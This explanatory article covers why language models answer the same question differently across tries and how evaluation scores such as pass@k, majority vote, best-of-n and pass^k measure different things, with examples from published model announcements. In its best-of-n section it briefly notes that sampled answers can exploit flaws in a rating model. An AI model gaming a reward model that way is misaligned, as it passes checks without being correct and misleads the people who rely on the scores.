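# First Answers and Best Answers in Language Model Evaluation

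## Why does a model answer the same question differently each time?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text in response to a prompt. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The same model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next, so its score depends on how many answers the testers collect per question and how they use them. They may take a single answer, which is what a chatbot user usually reads, or they may collect many and average the scores, keep the best answer or submit the most common one.

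A question that circulated online in early 2026 asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put this question to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, 20 times with the same instructions. Seventeen answers recommended driving and three recommended walking. The three wrong answers were as orderly as the right ones, and each argued step by step for walking. A user who asks once gets only one of these answers, with no sign of whether it is right.

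### From scores to words

Models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support system with four possible next tokens. Looking up the order has a score of 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, these scores become probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

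The software then draws a token. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, generates a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose segment contains that number. It adds the token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. This repeats until the answer is complete, and the complete answer is called a sample. In the toy case, the software draws something other than the most likely token more than a third of the time, and a real answer involves hundreds or thousands of draws.

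Temperature changes how evenly probability is spread across the tokens before the draw. With the same four scores, the leading token's share is 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and 45% at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%. The formula is undefined at zero, so at that setting software usually skips the draw and always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

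### How one token changes the answer

Most of these draws only affect wording. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) hypothesizes that for a few of them, replacing the chosen token with a likely alternative would lead the rest of the text to a different outcome.

In Jo's car-wash transcripts, for example, the instructions required the model to write out the situation, task, action and result, in that order. The task line was mainly about the car in all 17 correct answers, something like getting the car to the car wash, and about the person in the three wrong ones. Every later token depended on that line, and once the stated goal was to move a person 100 meters, walking was a natural conclusion.

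Some invented numbers make the arithmetic visible. Suppose that the task line begins with the car 60% of the time and with the person 40% of the time. Suppose also that the answer ends in "drive" 98% of the time after the first opening and 10% of the time after the second. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.10, or about 63%. Greedy decoding always takes the car opening and always ends in "drive". Now lower the chance of the car opening from 60% to 45% and leave everything else alone:

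| Chance of the car opening | Correct at temperature 1 | Correct at temperature 0.5 | Correct under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 70% | 100% |
| 45% | 50% | 41% | 0% |

A modest change in one early probability moves the sampled result by 13 points at temperature 1 and switches the greedy result from always right to always wrong. Lowering the temperature helps in the first row and hurts in the second because it makes the most likely opening even more likely.

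There are real examples of the case in the bottom row. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes school math problems on which Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model from 2024, goes wrong at a single token under greedy decoding. In one problem, the model's top choice after "There are 4 friends" was a comma, and the solution then left out the friend whose birthday it was. A less likely continuation, "invited", led to the correct total. The researchers got the model to choose "invited" by adjusting its scores, and they offer the case as an illustration. Ordinary sampling would also have chosen it some of the time.

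### Temperature zero in practice

On a shared server, the same prompt often produces different texts even with greedy decoding (temperature zero), which involves no random draw. Horace He traced the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. The lab asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

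Rounding is part of the explanation. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1,000 plus 8, which rounds to 1,010.

Rounding alone cannot explain the variation, since a chip that repeats the same additions in the same order gets the same result. The order changes because of other people's traffic. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control. The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference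 in the last digit can change which of them comes first, and the texts then differ from that point on.

Such a difference can grow more when a model generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size or the number and version of the graphics chips could alter such a model's accuracy, even under greedy decoding. The Feynman experiment does not show a change in accuracy, because the lab counted different texts, and these can all be correct, as both birthplaces are.

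Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by writing kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts then came out identical. The kernels are slower, and in a speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) brought the method to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and *LLM-42* (2026) proposed another approach. By September 2026, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving software had begun to adopt such kernels. Still, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, from November 2026, describes how the same prompt can give different outputs at temperature zero depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch. Anyone who needs identical output has to find out how the server works, since the temperature setting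 does not guarantee it.

### The success probability of a question

If the model, prompt and settings stay fixed, each question has a probability p that a sampled answer is correct. The first answer a user receives is one such sample, so it is correct with probability p. For the car-wash question under Jo's instructions, 17 out of 20 answers were correct, so the best estimate of p is 85%. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 20 answers, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%.

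A single answer is much weaker evidence of how often a model is right. A developer posting as felix089, in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, gave a 50-meter version of the question to 53 models with no special instructions. Eleven were right on a single run, but when the developer ran every model ten more times, only five of those eleven were right every time. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, which suggests that its chance of answering correctly, p, is somewhere in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the wrong answer, "walk", all ten times in Opper's *10x run results*, the raw data from the test. If GPT-5 gets the question wrong, asking again could well produce a right answer, but asking Sonnet 4.5 again with the same bare prompt would almost never help.

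Within a single model, p also varies from question to question. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-5 mini, whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers was true or false, repeating each prompt ten times. About 80% of all answers matched the published findings. All ten answers were right for 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong for 13.9%. For the remaining 13% or so, some answers were right and others wrong. Cicek told Washington State University's *AI gets a D* that the answers to some of these were split five and five.

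Ten tries cannot fully separate these groups. If a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, it still has a 60% chance of getting ten correct answers in a row, so it would probably have given a wrong answer on some of the hypotheses that looked settled if it had been given more tries. The answer key may also contain errors, because a published study can be wrong about its own hypothesis. Neither problem affects the observation that identical prompts sometimes got opposite verdicts.

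### Why a greedy score can mislead

For years, researchers commonly ran benchmarks with greedy decoding, which takes little compute and is nearly repeatable. A greedy run follows one path per question and records a 1 or a 0, so it does not estimate p. A question with a p of 63% can count as a success, as in the table above, and one with a p of 50% can count as a failure. Over a whole benchmark, these errors may partly cancel out, but this is not guaranteed.

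*Beyond the Singular* (2025) compared greedy decoding with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, using four open models and four benchmarks. The two methods gave noticeably different scores. Even a modest number of samples gave a better estimate of the true chance of a correct answer than the greedy run. Scores from a single sample per question were unstable, especially on small benchmarks. The models date from 2024, but the reasoning does not depend on their age.

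A model's score under greedy decoding can overstate the quality of the answers people get with sampling switched on. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested a small model that answers questions about images, and found made-up details slightly less often under greedy decoding, in 34% of answers, than under two forms of sampling, in 35% and 38%.

Developers can no longer choose the temperature for some recent models. Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.2, its leading generally available model as of December 2026. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page requires developers to set the temperature to 1 or leave it unset. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a similar restriction. A developer who tried a temperature of 0.2 got an error message, quoted in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, saying that the model supported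 only the default of 1. Outside testers using these services therefore cannot do a greedy run.

### The model and the product

So far, p has referred to a model with a given prompt and settings. But people mostly use models through products, which add, among other things, a system prompt, the instructions that the product's maker places ahead of the user's message. In the car-wash experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 0 times out of 20 with no system prompt, 17 with the four-step framework, and 20 with the framework plus details about the user and the situation.

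A longer prompt can also lower accuracy. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line prompt, the model correctly recommended driving in all 100 trials. Jo then asked the question using the production prompt of InterviewMate, an interview-coaching product. That prompt contained the same four-step framework among more than 60 lines of other instructions. The model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

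Jo blames the drop on instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which pushed the conclusion ahead of the reasoning. One answer opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. That explanation is plausible, but the two prompts differed in many other ways and the experiment did not test the instructions separately. The drop is too large to be due to chance. A tester who had measured only the short prompt would have misled InterviewMate's users about the product.

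Products also set how much reasoning the model does before it answers. OpenAI offers GPT-6.1 Sol at five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, with medium as the default. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it raised the default in its coding tool, Claude Code, to "xhigh", the second-highest level. A benchmark run at maximum effort measures answers that users on the default setting don't get.

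Sometimes a different model answers. According to LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* page, requests to Claude Fable 5 that trigger its cybersecurity or biology filters go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, which Anthropic says happens in under 5% of sessions. Other products generate several answers and show the user only one.

Answers can also differ because of what the product adds to the prompt. Hydari and Iqbal point out that saved memories, retrieved documents and live web pages can all change between two requests that look the same to the user. The model then receives two different prompts, and no temperature setting will make the answers match. The blog post *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT essentially the same technical question. One got a flat no, and the other got a yes with directions. The author suspected the wording, the personal settings or the conversation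 history, but had no practical way to find out which.

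## What do average, best-of-n, majority-vote and every-time scores measure?

Two hypothetical models take the same ten-question test. Model A always answers the same six questions correctly and never gets the other four right. Model B has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. If someone asks either model a question picked at random from the test, the chance of a correct answer is 60%.

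The two models look very different once testers collect five answers per question:

| Score | What it measures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer success rate (pass@1) | Chance that one answer is correct | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | Chance that at least one of five answers is correct | 60% | 99% |
| Majority vote of five | Chance that the most common of five answers is correct | 60% | 68% |
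| Every-time rate (pass^5) | Chance that all five answers are correct | 60% | 8% |

The vote figure for Model B assumes that each question has only one possible wrong answer. Model A scores 60% on every measure because it is either always right or always wrong on a given question, so extra samples make no difference. Model B's score ranges from 8% to 99% depending on the measure. All of these figures are correct, but they describe different ways of using a model.

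### The average

The single-answer success rate, or pass@1, is the mean of p over the questions in a test. Testers estimate it by collecting n samples per question, dividing the number of correct ones, c, by n, and averaging over the questions:

avg@n = mean of c / n

Avg@n is an estimate of pass@1, so an avg@64 score does not mean the model had 64 chances to get each problem right. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to produce reasoning that software can check, notes that avg@n and pass@1 are exactly equal when testers compute them from the same samples. Extra samples make the estimate less noisy but do not raise or lower it on average. An avg@64 score is therefore a good description of the first answer a user can expect, as long as the test used the same prompt and settings as the product.

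A single run per question also estimates pass@1, but less precisely. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a paper on models that carry out multi-step tasks, objects that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

Model A and Model B both average 60%, although Model A scores 100% on six questions and 0% on four, while Model B scores 60% on all ten. This difference doesn't matter to someone who asks once, but it matters a great deal to someone who gets a wrong answer and asks again, because Model B then has another 60% chance of being right and Model A has none.

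### At least one correct answer

If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, the chance that k separate answers are all wrong is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is right is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, averaged over the questions

Model B has about a 1% chance (0.4 to the fifth power) of getting all five answers to a question wrong, so it has about a 99% chance of getting at least one right. For Model A, the chance of getting at least one right is 100% on six questions and 0% on the other four.

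The score goes back to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual way of estimating it. The 2021 paper also introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with an average of 7.7 automatic tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

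Most of the gain on a whole benchmark comes from questions that the model seldom gets right, as three of their example problems illustrate. A single Codex sample had a 90% chance of passing the tests on one, 17% on another and 0.5% on the third. With ten tries, the formula above gives chances of almost 100%, 84% and 5%. With 100 tries, the model is nearly certain to solve the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third.

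Temperature also affects the comparison. For one small model, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8, because a higher temperature produces more varied attempts. If a developer picks the best temperature for each score, a product that runs at a single temperature won't achieve both.

### Why the estimator has an unusual formula

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to generate five samples per question and count the questions with at least one success. This wastes information, since one success out of five counts the same as four. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 samples per problem, counted the correct ones, and calculated how often a smaller group taken from those 200 would contain a success:

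pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the questions

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer.

Lee (2025), in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, works through a case with ten samples, three of them correct, and k = 5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten samples, and 21 of these groups contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

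Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the original formula gives a result that is too low on average, because c/n is a noisy estimate of p and the formula is curved. For three successes in ten tries, the formula gives 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832, which would be right if p were known to be exactly 30%.

Suppose, for example, that p is 50% and a tester takes two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. The samples contain no correct answers a quarter of the time, one half the time, and two a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%. The estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%, which is the true value. The shortcut is equivalent to drawing from the pool and putting each sample back, so it can count the same wrong answer twice and miss the correct one.

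Chen and colleagues proved that their estimator gives the true value on average for any number of samples, n, that is at least k. The shortcut gives too low a value on average, even when n is more than five times k, though the gap shrinks as n grows. Two laboratories using the shortcut could therefore get different scores for the same model just because one took more samples.

The estimator can still be far from the true value in a single run. If p is 30%, the true pass@5 is 83%, but a run with three successes in ten gives an estimate of 92%, a run with one success gives 50%, and a run with none gives 0%. Over many runs, the estimates average 83%, compared with 76% for the shortcut. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) found that rankings based on pass@k are unstable when samples are few, and proposed a Bayesian score that ranks models in the same order as the plain average.

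### Someone has to pick the answer

Model B's 99% means that a correct answer is almost always among the five. A user needs a way to identify that answer to benefit from it. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples.

Best-of-n replaces the oracle with a real selector, such as a second model that has learned to rate answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) writes the score as an expected value. In plain notation:

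best-of-n = E[ g(the sample with the highest R) ]

R is the selector's rating and g is the true score, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If R always ranks correct answers above wrong ones, best-of-n equals pass@n. If R is unrelated to correctness, best-of-n equals the single-answer rate, because the selector is picking at random. If R always ranks wrong answers above correct ones, best-of-n equals the every-time rate, because the selector succeeds only when all n samples are correct. Best-of-5 for Model B could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 99%, so the score means little unless the developer states how the selector works.

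The Codex paper contains an early example of the gap. A version of the model with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when a problem counted as solved if any sample passed the tests, but 44.5% when the researchers chose only the sample with the highest average token log-probability.

Increasing n can also worsen results when a rating model selects the answer. More samples raise the chance that one is correct, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* points out that they also raise the chance that one exploits a flaw in the rating model.

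Readers can't tell which score a paper is using from its label alone. For example, *CARM* (2026), a paper on training methods, defines "best-of-k" as the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, which is pass@k and involves no real selector.

### The case for pass@k

Some settings have an oracle, or something close to one. A programmer may have a test suite that runs in seconds, and a proof assistant can check every step of a formal proof. Software can then generate answers until one passes and discard the rest. The user never sees the failures, so their only downside is the computing time they use.

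Under these conditions, Model B is much better than Model A. With a perfect checker, Model B would eventually solve all ten questions, using an average of 1.7 samples for each. Model A would still solve only six, however long it ran. A developer who compared only their averages would see a tie. For automated programming or theorem proving, pass@k is a better measure than pass@1 of what the whole system can do.

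The best-of-n score also helps researchers find out what a model can do at all. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) uses it to test whether a model's possible outputs include a correct line of reasoning, even if it is not the most likely one. An average almost hides such successes when they are rare. A problem that the model solves once in 200 tries adds only 1/200 as much to the average as one it solves every time, but the single success shows that the model can reach a solution.

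The main objection to pass@k is that a model can succeed by guessing. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values in the test set. A program choosing uniformly at random from those values would have a 97% chance of hitting the right one within 100 tries. With 8,192 tries per problem, the researchers' model reached a pass@k of 100% before any extra training. They argue that this is weak evidence about its reasoning. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns about large values of k and recommends keeping k between 2 and 32.

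This objection is strong for multiple-choice questions and short numerical answers but much weaker for long programs and formal proofs, because random text almost never passes a demanding test suite or a proof checker.

A checker that makes mistakes causes a different problem. Suppose a model writes a correct program 0.5% of the time and the tests accept 1% of its incorrect programs. Out of 1,000 samples, about five correct and ten incorrect programs would pass. The first program to pass would be wrong about two times out of three, and generating more programs would not improve those odds. If the benchmark relied on the same tests, it would still count the problem as solved. Formal proofs are less exposed to this problem, but a checker can only confirm that a proof is valid for the formal statement, which may be a bad translation of the original question.

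Most everyday questions have no automatic checker. Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a product usually has to choose among its answers without knowing which is correct, so pass@k overstates how often its users receive a correct answer.

### When a majority vote helps

One way to choose an answer without a checker is to generate k answers and submit the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method for step-by-step reasoning. With up to 40 samples per question, the method raised arithmetic scores on all four models tested, which are now long out of date. A voting score describes a product that generates several answers in the background and returns the most common one, rather than what a person gets from a single sample.

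If a question has only two possible answers and k is odd, the correct answer wins whenever it makes up more than half of the samples:

vote@k = sum of C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j), for every j greater than k/2

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, give an equivalent formula. It makes a vote amplify whichever answer is more likely:

| Chance that one answer is correct | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 | Vote of 101 |
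|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

On the car-wash question, a majority vote over five answers would raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's chance of being correct under Jo's instructions from about 85% to 97%. With the bare prompt, all five answers would have been "walk", which is wrong.

When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one doesn't need a majority of the samples, only more votes than any other answer. This helps when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose ties are broken at random. If Model B's wrong answers split evenly between two alternatives, its success rate with five votes rises from 68% to 77%. If no two wrong answers ever match, it rises to 93%.

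A majority vote over many samples helps when the correct answer is the model's most common answer, and hurts when a wrong answer is more common. Chen, Davis and colleagues give an example of each from a set of fact-checking questions, using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. On one question, the model gave the correct answer 67% of the time, so a large enough vote would almost always be right. On another, it gave the correct answer 34% of the time and one particular wrong answer 56% of the time. On that question, a vote over 25 samples lowers the chance of being right from 34% to roughly 12%, and a vote over 100 lowers it to about 1%.

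On a whole benchmark, the two effects can make the score rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model has an 85% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. A single answer is right 62.5% of the time. A vote of three raises this to 64.6%, because the easier questions improve quickly. By 25 votes, the model gets nearly all of the easier questions right but has become steadily worse on the harder ones, and the score is down to 57.7%. With unlimited votes, it would approach 50%. Chen, Davis and colleagues observed this pattern on real questions.

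Bay and Yearick measured the gap between how often a model produces a correct answer and how often a majority vote chooses it. They used published data with 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small Meta model from 2024, for each of 500 math problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time, and the vote's accuracy leveled off at 45%, but at least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems. Only 20% of the problems had a correct answer in more than half of the samples. More than half of the problems the vote got right were therefore ones the model usually got wrong, where the wrong answers were too scattered to win.

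On difficult multiple-choice questions, wrong answers are more likely to coincide because there are few options. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, for one small model and on 65.7% for another. These figures don't reflect how much accuracy changed on each question. Voting can still improve the overall score if it lowers accuracy from 10% to zero on many questions and raises it from 60% to nearly 100% on a few.

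Reasoning at length before answering can have two opposing effects on majority voting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, with reasoning switched on and off, on five benchmarks. The study measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched, which makes voting less effective. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, including from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on one math benchmark. But reasoning also cut the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 37% to 14%, so fewer questions were at risk. On that math benchmark, the effects roughly canceled out, and voting recovered about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning.

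This is a reason to be careful about treating agreement as a sign of correctness. If 90 of 100 samples agree, the user has learned which answer the model gives most often, but not whether it is right, and 900 more samples would not settle that. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, such as numbers or letters, so it doesn't suit essays, because two good ones will rarely match word for word.

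### Right every time

The every-time rate, pass^k, is the chance that all k answers to a question are correct:

pass^k = p^k, averaged over the questions

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, which have to change orders or rebook flights while following a company's rules. An airline that receives the same kind of request thousands of times gets little comfort from knowing that its agent handles it correctly at least once in five attempts. Their estimator is:

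pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the tasks

The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. GPT-5 answered the car-wash test correctly in seven of ten trials. Of the 252 possible groups of five trials, 21 contain only correct answers, so its estimated pass^5 is 8.3%.

The shortcut (c/n)^k would give 16.8%, about twice as much. It is too high on average for the same reason that the pass@k shortcut is too low. A popular explainer, *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), uses it for an agent with a 70% success rate and k = 3. With 100 samples, the shortcut gives 34.3% instead of 33.9%, but the error can be much larger with only ten samples and a larger k.

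That explainer applies the score to an agent handling three requests in a row, but the every-time rate describes repeated attempts at one task, such as many customers making the same request. The result can be very different if the requests differ. Model A has a pass^3 of 60% because it is always right on six questions, but a person who asks it three different questions picked at random from the test will get three correct answers only about 17% of the time. In τ-bench, a language model also plays the customer, so the wording of the conversation varies between trials, as does the agent's own sampling.

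Neither pass@k nor pass^k can be worked out from the average, but the average does set limits on them. If m is the single-answer success rate on a test, then:

m^k ≤ pass^k ≤ m ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the lower limit on pass^k, and Bay and Yearick prove the upper limit on pass@k. Model B reaches both limits, with a pass@5 of 99% and a pass^5 of 8%, because all of its questions are equally hard. Model A scores 60% on both measures because it gets each question either always right or always wrong. Any other model with a 60% average scores between these two models on both measures.

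Real models usually fall in between. In *CARM*, a version of Qwen3.5-9B answered competition math problems correctly 70% of the time on a single try. If every problem had been equally hard for it, four answers to the same problem would all have been correct about 25% of the time. The actual figure was 55%, so the model was far more consistent than multiplying the average by itself would suggest.

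Reporting both pass@k and pass^k therefore gives more information than reporting either alone. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, treats them as upper and lower bounds on performance, and treats a wide gap between them as a sign that the model can do a task but not consistently. At k = 5, the gap is zero for Model A and 91 points for Model B.

### Worst answers and thresholds

Many answers deserve partial credit. A doctor might give 90 points out of 100 to a medical answer that is accurate but omits a minor warning. Worst-at-k is the expected lowest score among k answers to the same question. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) collected ten answers to each of 60 cases, drew k of the ten scores for each case, and averaged the lowest scores across the cases.

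Suppose nine answers to a case score 90 and one scores 40. The average is still high, at 85. The lowest score is 40 in half of all possible groups of five and 90 in the rest, so worst-at-5 is the average of the two, 65. Worst-at-10 is 40. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, worst-at-k is the same as the every-time rate. *CARM* cautions that worst-at-k measures repeatability under ordinary conditions, not resistance to unusual inputs or deliberate attacks.

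Testers have to choose a pass mark to apply pass@k or pass^k to graded answers. *Claw-Eval* uses 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving the mark to 0.70 or 0.80 left the ranking of models by pass^3 largely unchanged, but marks of 0.60 and 0.90 changed it more.

A demand for success every time can also be too strict. One slip in 16 attempts makes a question count as a failure under pass^16, just as 16 slips would. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k, the chance that at least a chosen share τ of k answers is correct:

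G-Pass@k at τ ≈ sum of C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k), for every j from τk (rounded up) to k, averaged over the questions

Each term is the share of groups of k samples that contain exactly j correct answers. When the threshold τ is close to zero, one correct answer is enough and the score equals pass@k. When τ is 1, the score equals pass^k. With five answers and a threshold of 80%, at least four must be correct. Model B then scores 34%, while Model A stays at 60%. Liu and colleagues also average the score over thresholds from 50% to 100% to get a single measure of a model's stability.

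Cover@τ, from Dragoi and colleagues, does away with k. It is the share of questions on which the model's success rate is at least τ:

Cover@τ = share of questions with p ≥ τ

Model A's Cover@τ is 60% at every threshold above zero. Model B's is 100% up to a threshold of 60% and zero beyond that. When Cover@τ is plotted against τ, the area under each model's curve is 0.6. Dragoi and colleagues prove that this area always equals pass@1. They also show that pass@k is a weighted average of the same curve, with more weight on low thresholds as k increases. The curve shows the full distribution of p across questions, which the average leaves out, but estimating it takes many samples. With only ten samples per question, a question with a p of 75% will often appear to reach a threshold of 80%.

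Changing how often a model must solve a problem to get credit for it can reverse a ranking. Dragoi and colleagues trained a small 2024 model, Qwen2.5-7B, with several methods, including GRPO and PPO, and tested the resulting models on integration problems. The GRPO model had a higher single-answer rate than the PPO model, 59.7% to 57.9%, and solved more of the problems at least 20% of the time, 66% to 60%. But the PPO model solved more of them at least 80% of the time, 55.7% to 48.7%. A user with an automatic checker would have reason to prefer GRPO, while one who needs the same problem solved correctly repeatedly would be better off with PPO.

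## Which kind of score have AI developers published?

Between 2021 and early 2025, several well-known AI announcements featured scores that took dozens or even thousands of answers per question. By 2026, Anthropic was averaging the scores of several single answers by default, and OpenAI had published at least one single-attempt score beside a four-attempt score. Developers also choose how long the model reasons and which safety filters are on, and these choices can make a published score unrepresentative of the first answer a user gets.

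### The growth in samples, 2021 to 2024

The 2021 Codex paper reported its one-sample and 100-sample scores together in its abstract, so readers could see how much the extra attempts raised the score. Google's December 2023 announcement of Gemini Ultra was harder to interpret.

Google reported that Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It compared this with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, but the two models had taken the test in different ways. Gemini Ultra worked through each question 32 times, while GPT-4 answered once after seeing five sample questions with their answers. Google's technical report has figures for both methods:

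| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer after five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 samples with written reasoning | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 was ahead when each model answered once, and Gemini Ultra was ahead when each answered 32 times.

The 32-sample method submitted the majority answer only if enough of the samples agreed, and otherwise submitted the greedy answer. Google set the required level of agreement separately for each model, using other questions. Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% with greedy decoding, 85.0% with all 32 samples but without the agreement rule, and 90.0% with it, so most of the gain came from the rule. Users could not try Gemini Ultra that month, because Google's chatbot, then named Bard, ran the smaller Gemini Pro.

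OpenAI was more open about its methods when it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It used AIME, an American high-school math competition, and reported results for one sample per problem, a majority vote over 64 samples, and the best of 1,000 samples according to a scoring model. But o1 itself was not yet available. Subscribers got an early version, o1-preview, which did much worse:

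| Model | One sample | Vote of 64 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, available that day | 45% | 57% | No figure |
| o1, available from December 2024 | 74% | 83% | 93% |

The number that described a subscriber's first answer was 45%, less than half of the highest number in the announcement.

The same announcement shows how much a selector can add. OpenAI tested a version of o1 with extra programming training on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many programs for each problem and picked 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, while picking at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, enough for a gold medal. The score of 213 is a fair contest result, since human contestants also get 50 submissions, but it doesn't measure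 how good the system's first program was.

In December 2024, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's next model, o3, on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few colored grids. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reported 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, but gave no score for a single sample. The larger run used 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize put the cost of the smaller run at about $20 per puzzle, which implies roughly $3,400 for the larger one.

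When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it again and got 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Fewer samples cannot explain all of the drop, because OpenAI had confirmed that the public o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. Neither of the December scores was therefore a score for the released model.

### The Grok 3 chart

These announcements had mostly compared a developer's own models or given readers enough detail to make a fair comparison. A public argument broke out in February 2025, when Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of scores on the 2025 AIME. The chart showed Grok 3's reasoning version at 93.3%, above OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, but Grok 3's score included a majority vote over 64 samples, while o3-mini's was its single-answer rate. A lighter shade marked the part of Grok 3's bar that the vote added.

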